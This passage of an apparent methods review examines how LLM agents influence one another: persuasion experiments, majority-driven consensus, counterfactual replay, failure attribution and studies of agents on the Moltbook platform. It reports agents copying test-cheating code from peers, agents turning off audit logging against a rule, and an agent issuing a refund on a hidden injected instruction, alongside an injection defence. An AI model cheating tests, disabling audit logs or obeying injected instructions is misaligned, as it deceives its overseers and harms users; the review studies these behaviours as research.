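These scores do not fully separate persuasion from changes that happen simply because the listener is asked again. The first answers came from ten fresh attempts. In the second round, the listener also saw one of its earlier answers and an instruction to reconsider. Laustsen and colleagues did not test how often listeners changed their answers when they reconsidered without a speaker.

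The closest check was to show listeners a speaker who agreed with them. Most models then kept their answers, which suggests that the request to reconsider did not by itself make them switch. But the speaker's agreement may have kept some listeners from changing answers they would otherwise have changed.

Llama 8B's results show how misleading the scores can be without such a check. On sarcasm texts where it had always given the less common label, Llama 8B shifted towards the other label by 0.84 when Llama 70B disagreed with it and by 0.83 when Llama 70B agreed. Llama 70B's opinion therefore made almost no difference, although the 0.84 alone would suggest strong influence. The figure for disagreement comes from only 20 texts, compared with 369 for agreement.

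The missing baseline also weakens the finding that listeners matter more than speakers. If some models readily change their answers whenever they have to reconsider, they will get high influence scores with every speaker. Differences between speakers for the same listener are easier to interpret, because the listener had to reconsider in every case. The comparison is still imperfect, since each pair disagreed on different texts.

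Backfire scores have a similar problem. Suppose a listener answers "sarcastic" half the time, then sees one of its own "literal" answers and a speaker's "sarcastic" one. If it then answers "sarcastic" only 10% of the time, its backfire score is −0.4. It may have reacted against the speaker, or it may have stayed consistent with its own earlier answer. When Laustsen and colleagues hid Qwen 72B's own answer, its backfire score with Llama 70B went from −0.58 to −0.03, and its influence score rose from 0.13 to 0.76. Most of this backfire therefore probably came from Qwen staying consistent with its own answer.

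*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) included the missing condition, in which models revise their estimates without hearing from a peer. Eight small models appear to have first stated how likely a claim was. They then gave a new probability, either after hearing a peer's estimate or with no peer message. Suppose a model starts at 50%, hears a peer's estimate of 80%, and moves to 65%. If it would have moved to 60% without the peer, only 5 of the 15 percentage points are the peer's effect.

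Many answers moved outside the range between the model's starting figure and the peer's. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened in 41.4% of cases, but only 3.7% were moves against the direction in which the model drifted with no peer. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 38.0% and 4.9%. Most of these moves could therefore have been the models' own drift. Drift could also explain Dhayalkar's finding that models often moved away from a peer, because that measure starts from the model's earlier figure instead of from where it would have drifted alone.

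### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

If each agent tends to follow the majority, this influence on individuals can lead the whole group to agree. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied this in groups of up to 1,000 agents, using ten models (*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026).

The options were two arbitrary letters, such as k and z, and half the agents started with each. At each step, the software picked one agent at random and showed it the current choices of all the others, listed under random names. The agent then chose which option to support. Agents had no memory, did not see their own previous choice, and were not told to agree.

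The researchers had to prevent a shared preference from looking like influence. Models strongly preferred "yes" to "no", so a group choosing between those words might have agreed without any agent following another. The researchers therefore labelled the options with meaningless letters and randomly swapped the labels during each run, so that a preference for one letter would favour each option equally often.

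De Marzo and colleagues describe the group's state by m, the number of agents supporting the first option minus the number supporting the second, divided by the total. If 60% support the first option, m is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\beta m)+1\big]$$

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The number β, called the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0, an agent chooses either option with equal probability. Since agents have no memory and see only the list, the curve shows the causal effect of the other agents' choices.

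If β is 2 and 60% of the group supports the first option, the next agent chooses it with probability 0.69, so the majority tends to grow. Applying the formula repeatedly gives 69%, 82%, 93% and 97%, and support settles at about 98%. If β is 0.5, the same majority shrinks to 55%, 52% and 51%. For small majorities, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so a majority grows when β is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

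Unanimity needs a stronger majority force. When everyone else agrees, an agent still picks the other option with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2\beta}} \approx e^{-2\beta}$$

At β = 2, this is 1.8%. A group of 50 would have about one dissenter at a time and could often reach full agreement, but a group of 1,000 would have about 18. In a group of N agents, the expected number of dissenters falls below one when β exceeds roughly ½ ln N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

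In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while those running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, β fell as groups grew. The estimated limit for full agreement was about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B, 80 with GPT-4o and 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. The results for the largest groups are less certain because the researchers timed only one GPT-4 Turbo group of 1,000.

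Researchers disagree about why β falls. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that models follow a strong majority in groups of any size but have more trouble recognising a weak one in a long list. De Marzo and colleagues had earlier asked models to find the more common letter in a list, and accuracy did not fall sharply as the lists grew. But a model that can count when asked to may not count when asked for an opinion. Giving models two totals instead of a list of names would help settle the question.

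De Marzo and colleagues call the result coordination. It is clearly influence, but whether it is coordinated action in the sense used here depends on whether the agents were trying to match each other or just copying the majority. To test this, an experimenter could tell the agents to divide evenly between the options. Agents adjusting to a joint goal would then move away from the majority. De Marzo told Öz (2026), for *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the study does not show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

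A group can also converge with little influence between its members if every agent drifts towards the same answer. Dhayalkar ran groups of 12 agents in several network layouts. Changing the layout moved their average belief in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

### From one message to a longer exchange

Scripting messages lets an experimenter control what an agent hears, but the scripts may not resemble what another agent would write. In one of Vaid's comparisons, 48 of 84 agents copied cheats that other agents had written, but only 11 of 84 copied cheats written by the experimenter. Scripted messages can therefore make influence look weaker than it is, although a particularly persuasive script could make it look stronger.

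The exchanges were also short. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, the teammate posted once. Listeners in the Laustsen and colleagues experiment heard one opposing answer, and agents in the De Marzo and colleagues experiment had no memory of earlier rounds. None of these experiments shows what happens when agents argue, check each other's claims or learn whom to trust.

Laustsen and colleagues also tested mainly disagreements, and gave each type equal weight however many texts it contained. When GPT-OSS heard from Gemma about sarcasm, one type contained 15 texts and another more than 7,000 before the researchers capped it. The scores therefore describe how a pair behaves across possible disagreements, not how often one model would change another's answer in ordinary use. Scores for two copies of one model come only from texts on which that model gave both answers.

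Vaid's largest experiment followed influence over several steps. It used 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first problem, where the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 other agents cheated, although the planted cheater was also present.

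Even on the first problem, the planted agent may not have started all the cheating, because some agents cheated before any neighbour had. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none when the record was empty. The network's honest agents failed the faulty test in the same way, so their failures may have encouraged some of the cheating. To measure how much cheating the planted agent caused, Vaid would have to run the same networks without it.

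## Replaying recorded runs with one step changed

After a group of agents does something unexpected, an investigator can sometimes restart the recorded run from the middle with one message or action changed. Researchers call this counterfactual replay. Most of the experiments described so far estimated average effects over many runs, whereas a replay starts from the files, messages and mistakes of one run.

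The procedure has six steps:

1. Save the complete state before each step of the run, including files, each agent's history and any random number generators.
2. Choose a step and restore the state from just before it.
3. Delete the message or action at that step, replace it, or resample it by letting the same agent decide again.
4. Let the agents regenerate everything that follows.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and run the same number of replays with nothing changed.
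6. Compare how often each outcome occurs in the two sets of replays.

Regenerating the later steps is essential. Suppose a planner tells a coder to use an outdated library and a tester later complains about it. If an investigator changes the planner's message but keeps the rest of the log, the coder still uses the old library and the tester still complains, so the message seems to have had no effect. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) used both kinds of replay in repeated two-player games. It kept the recorded history fixed to measure how a message affected an agent's next choice, and regenerated the whole game to show how a change inside a model spread through it.

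Unchanged replays are just as important, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, Chidichimo (2026) studied 220 cases in which agents scheduling a meeting had accepted a false claim that somebody was travelling. When Chidichimo asked the same agents again with the complete conversation, they gave the false answer only 58% of the time, so a single unchanged replay would often have avoided it. Removing selected messages lowered the rate to 2%. The removal's effect was therefore 56 percentage points, rather than the 98 suggested by a comparison with the recorded answers, all of which were false.

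Setting a model's temperature to 0, which should make it always choose its most likely next word, does not fully solve this problem. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tested how rewording one player's speeches affected 30 social deduction games. The model could give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, so the experimenters ran two unedited replays for each player and day. The edited and unedited replays reused the same saved model outputs up to the first reworded speech, so they could differ only after it.

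A replay can also differ from the original run because the saved state is incomplete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then continued from each state using a fixed program instead of a language model. Five copies of each state always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers, so every copy restarted from the same wrong position. Saving that position removed the differences.

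Agreement between copies is therefore not enough, and an investigator has to compare a replay with the original run. Using the same random numbers matters most when they determine the direction of an influence, as in the earlier example of an agent that combined another's vote with a hidden bit. Exact replay may be impossible when the model runs on a vendor's servers, and the investigator can then only compare distributions.

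### The step that committed the agent

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses replay to find the step that caused a bad outcome. In one example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation.

Suppose the agent would decide on a refund in 40% of fresh attempts and always carries out its decision. Replaying from the lookup leads to a refund 40% of the time, even though the lookup was harmless, because the agent also makes the decision again. Replaying from the decision also gives 40%, while replaying from the refund itself gives 100%. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which resampling still reliably changes the outcome, which here is the decision, and calls it the point of commitment.

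Resampling can only identify steps where the agent might have acted differently. If the hidden instruction made the agent choose a refund every time, resampling the decision would change nothing. The investigator would have to delete the instruction instead. Shah's software allows this and can also force an action, replace a tool's result, or switch to another model from a chosen step onward.

### When either message is enough

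Testing one step at a time can miss influence. Suppose agents A and B each tell a payment agent that an invoice is genuine, and either message is enough to make it pay. If an investigator deletes only one of the messages, the payment agent still has the other and pays. Each deletion on its own has zero effect, although deleting both messages would stop the payment.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide an outcome among several contributors. Let v(S) be the probability of payment when only the messages in S remain. For n messages, the Shapley value of message i is

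$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\,\not\ni\, i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

This is the average change in the probability of payment when message i joins the others, over all the orders in which an investigator could add them. For A's message, the calculation is

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\big[v(A)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(A,B)-v(B)\big]=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac12$$

B's message also gets one half. However, both values would be the same if the payment agent needed both messages:

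| | Pays after one message | Pays after both | Effect of deleting A's message | Shapley value of A's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either message is enough | Yes | Yes | 0 | ½ |
| Both messages are needed | No | Yes | 1 | ½ |

To prevent the outcome, an operator would have to block both messages if either is enough to cause it, but only one if the payment agent needs both. It is therefore better to report the result for each combination as well as the Shapley values.

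Shah estimates Shapley values for steps by keeping some as they were and resampling the others. The method worked on a small artificial model in which failure required two bad steps. It gave those two steps values of 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to nearly the correct total of 0.91, and gave an irrelevant third step a value near zero. Shah reports no comparable test on real agents, where nobody knows the correct values in advance.

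Chidichimo instead measures how necessary and how sufficient each message is. If M is the full set of messages and h(S) is how strongly the model favours an action after reading the messages in S, then

$$\text{necessity}_i=h(M)-h(M\setminus\{i\}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}_i=h(\{i\})-h(\varnothing)$$

Each of two messages is sufficient but not necessary if either one is enough to produce the agent's action, and necessary but not sufficient if the agent needs both. In constructed conversations with two interchangeable messages, agents broke a rule 99% of the time. Removing the single most necessary message lowered the rate to 81%, while removing the group that Chidichimo's method selected lowered it to 7%.

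Redundant messages were also common when agents wrote the messages themselves. In a software-deployment task, agents broke a rule by turning off audit logging in 503 of 2,400 decisions. Chidichimo could analyse 485 of these and classified 61% as redundant and only 5% as requiring several messages together. In the redundant cases, 93% of the violations still occurred after the most necessary message was removed. An investigator who deleted one message at a time would have missed most of the influence in these cases.

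By contrast, *Agent That Matters* reports that in hierarchical teams, removing one agent at a time gives results similar to Shapley values. This could be because agents with separate jobs rarely duplicate one another's work.

### Ranking agents in a workflow

*CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to rank agents by their influence on a workflow's final output. A language model rewrites one agent's output to be as different as possible while remaining a valid response, and the later agents run again. The influence score combines the change in the final text, adjusted for the size of the rewrite, with the change in the order in which agents run.

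The test set had 30 workflows with 230 functions. CAIR agreed with the reference ranking on the most influential agent in 76% of cases and on the full order in 29%. The share of cases in which each method identified the same top agent as the reference was:

| Workflow | CAIR | Network position alone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in a fixed chain | 35% | 48% | 19% |
| One agent directs the others | 100% | 100% | 17% |
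| One agent selects a chain | 93% | 0% | 12% |
| All | 76% | 49% | 16% |

"Network position" here is a standard measure that scores an agent highly if it is connected to other well-connected agents. It did better than CAIR on chains and as well as CAIR when one agent directed the others, so replay was mainly useful where the path depended on the request.

These figures measure agreement with another estimate, because the agents' true influence was unknown. That estimate came from a statistical model that predicted final outputs from 150 unaltered runs of each function, so it could reflect correlation rather than influence. CAIR also replays each change only once, so some of the measured effect may be ordinary variation between runs.

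### Errors that matter only together

Philosophers and computer scientists use the term "actual causality" for what caused a particular outcome, as opposed to what tends to cause such outcomes. *CAM* (Lyu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which a set of events caused an outcome if changing all of them, possibly while holding some other events fixed, would have prevented the outcome, and changing only some of them would not have. For example, if two messages were sent and either alone was enough to trigger a payment, the cause is the two messages together.

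Lyu and colleagues applied this idea to teams of agents that write code. They divided the team's plans into 12 parts, such as the problem statement, data structures and programming language. Starting from runs that produced correct code, they replaced parts with realistic errors and searched for the smallest combinations that made the code fail. They limited the search to 100 runs per problem and five parts per combination.

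Errors in the problem statement usually caused failure on their own. The choice of programming language mattered mostly in combination with other parts of the plan, and 79% of the harmful combinations that included it also included at least one other part. A team that checked each part separately could therefore miss plans whose parts don't work together.

To test whether the results were useful, the researchers improved the three parts ranked most important in 216 failed runs and reran them. This repaired 73.6% of the failures, compared with 27.8% when they improved three random parts. The comparison accounts for runs that would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. It supports using the ranking to choose what to repair, but it does not show that those parts caused the original failures, because adding detail to a sound plan can also help.

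### Predicting a replay without running it

Replaying every step takes a lot of computation, so *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) trains a program to predict which deletions would change a run most. The program uses 13 features of the log, such as how central an event is and whether the agents disagreed. The paper trains and tests it on 163,815 events whose effects were known.

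On kinds of logs missing from its training data, the program's top five events included 93% of the five that replay ranked highest. It ran in milliseconds and needed no new replays. A method that replayed about 12 events per log found 91%. But choosing events at random found 45%, which suggests that many logs had only about 11 events. Most of the logs also came from converted question-answering and similar datasets, not real multi-agent systems.

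The program also has the limits of the replays it learned from, which deleted one event at a time and had no randomness. If either of two messages was enough to cause a payment, deleting only one would not have prevented it, so the replays would have marked both as unimportant. A program that predicted the replay results perfectly would repeat this mistake.

### Influence, results and failures

An agent's effect on another agent can differ from its effect on the final result or on a failure. Suppose a researcher agent persuades a writer agent to include a false figure, and an editor agent removes it. The researcher influenced the writer but did not change the final report. If a formatting agent then rearranges every page, it changes the report a lot, but if the report fails because of a missing source, the formatting agent did not cause that failure.

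| Source | What the method changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chidichimo | Groups of messages | Another agent's decision |
| Giloni and colleagues | One agent's output | The final text and the order of agents |
| Lyu and colleagues | Parts of a plan | Whether the final code is correct |
| Shah | One or more steps | The probability of a bad outcome |
| Cha and colleagues | Nothing; it predicts the effect of deletions | Changes in the outcome and course of a run |

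Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, isolated a message's effect on the agent receiving it by removing or scrambling that message and keeping the rest of the receiver's input fixed. With a small Qwen model, 5.7% of messages corrected the receiver's answer, 1.2% made a right answer wrong, and the other 93% did neither. These figures do not measure how removing or scrambling a message would have affected the rest of the team.

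The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) notes that an action's effect on the outcome often passes through other agents' responses. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* gives a formula that separates this part of the effect from the rest. The formula would help distinguish an agent that caused harm directly from one that led others to cause it.

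Researchers studying failures usually look for a single agent and step to blame. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Three experts labelled this error by reading the logs of 184 failures. The best automated methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

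Later methods improved on this. Cha and colleagues quote 39% for Claude Sonnet 4 on the shorter, automatically generated cases and 19% on the longer, hand-built ones. Their own program, which makes its predictions without a language model, scored 37% and 24%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a new best result for identifying the step.

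Some of the remaining error comes from the labels. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the cases and found 14 of the labels uncertain. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. In one uncertain case, a supervising agent told a web-browsing agent to click on something that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Both agents made a mistake, so a label that blames only one is arbitrary.

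Ma and colleagues tested suspected causes by editing a plan or message and running the system again. This turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. Sometimes several edits could each repair the same failure, so a successful repair doesn't show that the edited step was the only cause. Unedited replays are still needed to measure how many failures would have disappeared by chance.

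### Using replay on live systems

A live system's log may not contain enough information to restore the run. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services as limits on replay. For example, a log may show that an agent searched a customer database, but the database may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

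Replaying tools that act on the world can also be dangerous. An investigator who replays a payment with the real tool may pay the supplier twice. Shah avoids this with simulated tools. A simulated tool can return the answers recorded in the log, but it needs another source of answers for new requests that the agent makes after the change.

*AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against malicious instructions hidden in tool results, replays a run only until the agent proposes an action. Across replays, it varies whether the agent sees the user's real request and whether the tool result still contains suspicious text. If the agent proposes a transfer even without the user's request, but not after the software removes the suspicious text, the tool result probably caused the proposal. Stopping at the proposal avoids side effects, but doesn't show how other agents would have responded.

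The vendor may also have updated the model since the original run, in which case the replay tests a different agent. Replaying the run without edits can reveal a large change, because the result will no longer resemble the original.

The time replays take limits how much an investigator can test. Replaying a run of J agent actions once from every action takes roughly J²/2 actions. One of Giloni and colleagues' workflows had 13 actions and took 24 minutes to analyse. They estimate that 15 requests with 70 actions each would take about a week. Repeating each replay 20 times would take about 20 weeks. A run with 70 actions also has 2,415 pairs of actions, some of which might have an effect only when both actions are changed. Investigators can save time by using a quick prediction to choose which steps to replay first.

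### Randomised trials in operation

The replay results from Chidichimo, Giloni and colleagues, and Lyu and colleagues come from games, simulations and benchmark tasks, so the same effects may be larger or smaller in everyday use. An operator could test this with a randomised trial, for example by withholding a message board from randomly chosen teams of agents for a month and comparing their errors and completed tasks with those of teams that kept it. This would measure the board's average effect in normal conditions, without restoring any past state.

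The operator should randomise whole teams, because agents in the same team affect one another. Suppose a team completes 70% of its tasks when every agent has the message board and 50% when none does. If only half the agents lose access, the others may pass on what they read, and the agents without access may still complete 65%. The measured effect would then be 5 percentage points instead of 20. It could also be too large if the agents with the message board reached a shared test server first and kept the others waiting.

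Researchers call this design a cluster-randomised trial. The clusters have to be separate in practice, so two teams that share a package cache or code repository may need to count as one. The analysis also has to allow for similar results among agents on the same team. A team of 10 agents whose results have a correlation of 0.3 counts as about 2.7 independent agents by the earlier formula for the effective number of agents, so 40 such teams count as about 108 agents instead of 400. Adding agents in new teams therefore helps more than adding the same number to existing teams.

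If every team needs the message board eventually, the operator can randomise the order in which they get it. The operator can also switch each team's access on and off in randomly chosen weeks, which allows comparisons within the same team. But agents with long-term memory may keep using what they learned from the board after losing access, which would make the board's effect look smaller.

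## Observing agents on public platforms and in markets

An operator can run a randomised trial on its own agents, but a researcher studying other people's agents usually has only the public record. The largest such record comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post in topic-based communities and comment and vote on one another's posts, while people are only supposed to watch. Most of the agents use OpenClaw, a free program that runs on the owner's computer, wakes the agent at set intervals (a "heartbeat") and has it follow a checklist downloaded from Moltbook.

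For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents up to October 6, 2026. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%, so studies of the first weeks describe an unusual period.

Across Moltbook, as on Reddit, the rate of new comments on a post falls roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age. A post with ten times as many comments gets only about six times as many upvotes on Moltbook, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. Neither pattern shows that agents influence one another. If the site shows new posts first, new comments will become less frequent as a post ages even if every agent decides independently.

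### What the record leaves out

The record contains each agent's name, profile, posts and comments, with their times and votes. It does not contain the agent's model, the private file in which its owner describes its personality, any instructions the owner gave while it was running, or what the agent read before it wrote. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that only 1.5% of agents named a model in their profiles.

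These gaps matter because private settings can change behaviour a great deal. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 of their own agents on Moltbook for a week and varied one setting at a time. Five agents used the same Google model with different personality files, and their average message length ranged from 9 to 261 words. Someone who saw only the messages would be unlikely to guess that the agents at the two extremes shared a model. Four agents with the same files but different models averaged between 96 and 216 words. Each setting had only one agent, so the exact figures could change in a repeat.

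The record also doesn't reliably show who owns which agents. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents registered early on. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts that owners had linked to their agents, nearly all with a single agent, and concluded that nobody was running coordinated groups. However, 71% of those accounts had a default picture and no description, so one person could easily have created many of them.

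Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, looked for signs of common ownership in the agents' behaviour instead. Of 27,269 agents, 13.7% had similar names, were active at the same times or posted duplicate text. In the largest case, 136 agent names posted the same cryptocurrency command 2,411 times. A researcher who treated those names as separate agents would find very strong statistical dependence between them, but one owner running one script probably produced the posts.

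### Looking for owners in the rhythm of posts

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used timing to separate agents running on their own from agents that people were steering. An agent left alone should post when its heartbeat wakes it, whereas an owner can tell it to post at any moment. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a coefficient of 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give 1.5.

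The data covered 55,932 agents over two weeks, and 9,838 of them had posted often enough to classify. Li counted the 15.3% with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% above 1 as influenced by people.

But agents can easily post irregularly without human help. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. Its coefficient is then √(1 − p), so p must be above 0.75 for the agent to count as autonomous. If p is 0.25, the coefficient is 0.87.

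Changes to the site could raise a regular agent's coefficient of variation above 1. Moltbook was offline for about two days in the middle of Li's data, and Li describes no correction for the outage. An agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one gap of 44 hours has a coefficient of about 1.5, so it would count as influenced by people under Li's rule. Moltbook also shortened the heartbeat from a few hours to 30 minutes on February 5, so an agent that followed both schedules exactly would look irregular too.

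Zerhoudi and colleagues interpreted irregular timing in the opposite way, as a sign of automatic scripts. Of the 100 most active agents near the end of their data, 99 were irregular, with rapid bursts of activity between long pauses. One had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, faster than any person could type. Their measure included comments and Li's did not, but irregular timing alone can't show whether a person was involved.

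Li relied mainly on Moltbook's shutdown to check the classification. After a security breach, the site was offline from January 31 to February 3 by Li's account, and every agent needed new login details when the site returned. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% of agents overall. Li concluded that people had first brought back the agents they were steering.

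This is weak support, because every agent needed a person to log it in again. The order of return may only show which owners were paying attention, and those owners did not necessarily tell their agents what to write. Elsewhere in the paper, Li argues that regular agents returned before human-steered ones, citing a 47.9% share of regular agents between February 3 and 6. The dates are also uncertain. Li calls the shutdown 44 hours long but gives exact times that are 68 hours apart, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report a burst of activity around February 1 and 2.

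Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, including claims of consciousness and a mock religion about crustaceans, to the first posts that used related keywords. Li could classify the rhythm of only four of the six agents that wrote these posts, and none of the four was clearly regular. Four agents picked at random from all those classified would include no regular one about 51% of the time (0.847⁴), so this result is weak evidence about where the themes came from.

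The evidence for a common operator is much better for four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, or 32% of all comments in the early data. When several of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Fast reactions alone would not be suspicious, since Zhang and colleagues found that the median post got its first comment within 16 seconds. But 99.8% of the four accounts' dated comments came on a single day, and all four nearly stopped commenting after that. Their comments were also more varied than those of ordinary accounts, so a search for duplicate text would have missed them.

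Daily cycles are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found that agents were most active during business hours in North America and Europe, and suggested that owners were running most of them interactively. But an agent that runs on a laptop also stops when its owner closes the lid at night, even if the owner never tells it what to post.

### When the platform changes its instructions

Moltbook's checklist is public, so researchers can date the changes to it and compare behaviour before and after. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and identified six changes. Their data covered 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments up to March 9. A limit on comments at the end of January had no visible effect, but behaviour shifted around the other five:

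| Change in 2026 | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 5: heartbeat every 30 minutes | Posts that got a comment | 90.1% | 32.0% |
| February 8: limits on an agent's first day | Actions per new agent on its first day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| February 14: ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| February 25: puzzle to solve before posting, looser rules on following | Posts per day | 12,176 | 31,629 |
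| About March 1: new checklist, with advice not to post just because time has passed | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that agents respond to firm limits and explicit steps in the checklist but ignore general advice. For example, the site had always encouraged upvoting, but agents rarely upvoted comments. When upvoting became a step in the checklist, the share of comments with upvotes rose only slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%.

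This design has no comparison group because every agent downloads the same files. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of the cryptocurrency ban. Cryptocurrency posts fell by 83%, but their share of the main community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so other posts must have dropped from about 35,300 to 7,500 a day, or by 79%. Something reduced nearly all posting that week, and the ban can account for only a small part of the fall in cryptocurrency posts.

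There is better evidence that the limits on new agents had an effect, because the change in activity matches the rule. Agents could make at most 20 comments on their first day, and total actions fell by 88% while the number of posts hardly changed. But comments had surged the week before, peaking at 2.2 million in a day, so the fall may partly reflect the end of that surge. If the site blocked extra comments, the fall also reflects what the site allowed rather than how agents respond to instructions. Moltbook could separate these explanations by giving a new checklist to randomly chosen agents a week before the rest.

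Zerhoudi and colleagues also identified the agents' models as the source of behaviour that stayed the same through all six changes, including a flattering tone, similar self-descriptions and similar vocabulary across communities. However, the changes mostly concerned how often agents posted and what they did on the site, so there was little reason for their tone to change. The private personality files may also have stayed the same throughout, and Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that those files strongly affect how agents write.

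A shared instruction can also make agents seem to agree. Every example of posting in the 41 archived copies used the community "general", and 63% of all posts ended up there. This could happen without any agent following another. The examples probably aren't the whole explanation, because automatic cryptocurrency commands made up 64% of the posts in that community.

### Hostile threads and unchanged habits

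Two studies seem to disagree about whether Moltbook's agents influence one another at all. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents changed what they wrote about after contact with others. Whenever an agent commented on a post, the researchers used a program to score how similar in meaning that post was to the agent's last 20 posts before the comment and its first 20 after it. If the agent had picked up ideas from the post, the later posts should have resembled it more than the earlier ones did.

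They found no such shift. The changes in similarity centred on zero and looked much like the changes for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. This baseline is useful because a news event might draw many agents towards the same subject at once.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on votes. They divided each agent's posts into batches of ten and checked whether each batch was closer in meaning to the best-rated posts in the batch before it than to the worst-rated ones. It was not, and the results looked the same when they shuffled the votes. The test may have had little chance of finding an effect, because over half of all posts on Moltbook get no upvotes, so the best and worst posts in many batches would have had nearly the same score. The heartbeat checklist also didn't include an instruction to look at replies to the agent's own posts until about March 1,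 after Li and colleagues had finished. As in the Tampere experiment, agents may have had feedback available but not looked at it.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 148,335 agents over the site's first month and found that hostility seemed to spread within threads. A language model labelled posts and comments as hostile if they attacked another agent. Under hostile posts, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% under ordinary posts. After a hostile first comment, 25.9% of later comments were hostile, compared with 11.1% otherwise.

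Some of this difference may come from the subject of the thread. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 36% of political content on Moltbook as insulting or hateful, compared with 0.5% of technical content. A thread about politics could therefore start and stay hostile even if no agent reacted to another. One agent commenting repeatedly could also produce the pattern, since in 40% of threads with comments, a single agent other than the thread's author wrote more than half of the comments.

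Even if the hostility was contagious, the two results would be compatible, because a message can change an agent's next reply without changing its later behaviour. For example, an agent might answer an insult sharply because the insult is in its prompt. The next time it runs, the exchange is no longer in its prompt, and it writes about its usual subject. Feng and colleagues would count the sharp reply as contagion, but Li and colleagues would find no influence, because they looked at the subject of the agent's next 20 posts, which typically take two to four days to appear.

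Feng and colleagues also claimed that agents respond strongly to upvotes, which is harder to reconcile with the other study. After an agent's most popular post, the average similarity between its posts and its stated personality fell from 0.345 to 0.256. But the same paper shows that agents drift from their stated personalities over time anyway. Without a comparison with agents whose posts got few votes, we can't tell whether the popular post contributed to the drop.

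A researcher could settle the question about hostility with planted agents like those Wilson and colleagues used. The agents would publish a polite or a hostile version of the same opinion, chosen at random, and the researcher would compare the replies. Since both versions would have the same subject, any reliable difference in how hostile the replies were would have to come from the wording.

### Choosing similar neighbours or becoming like them

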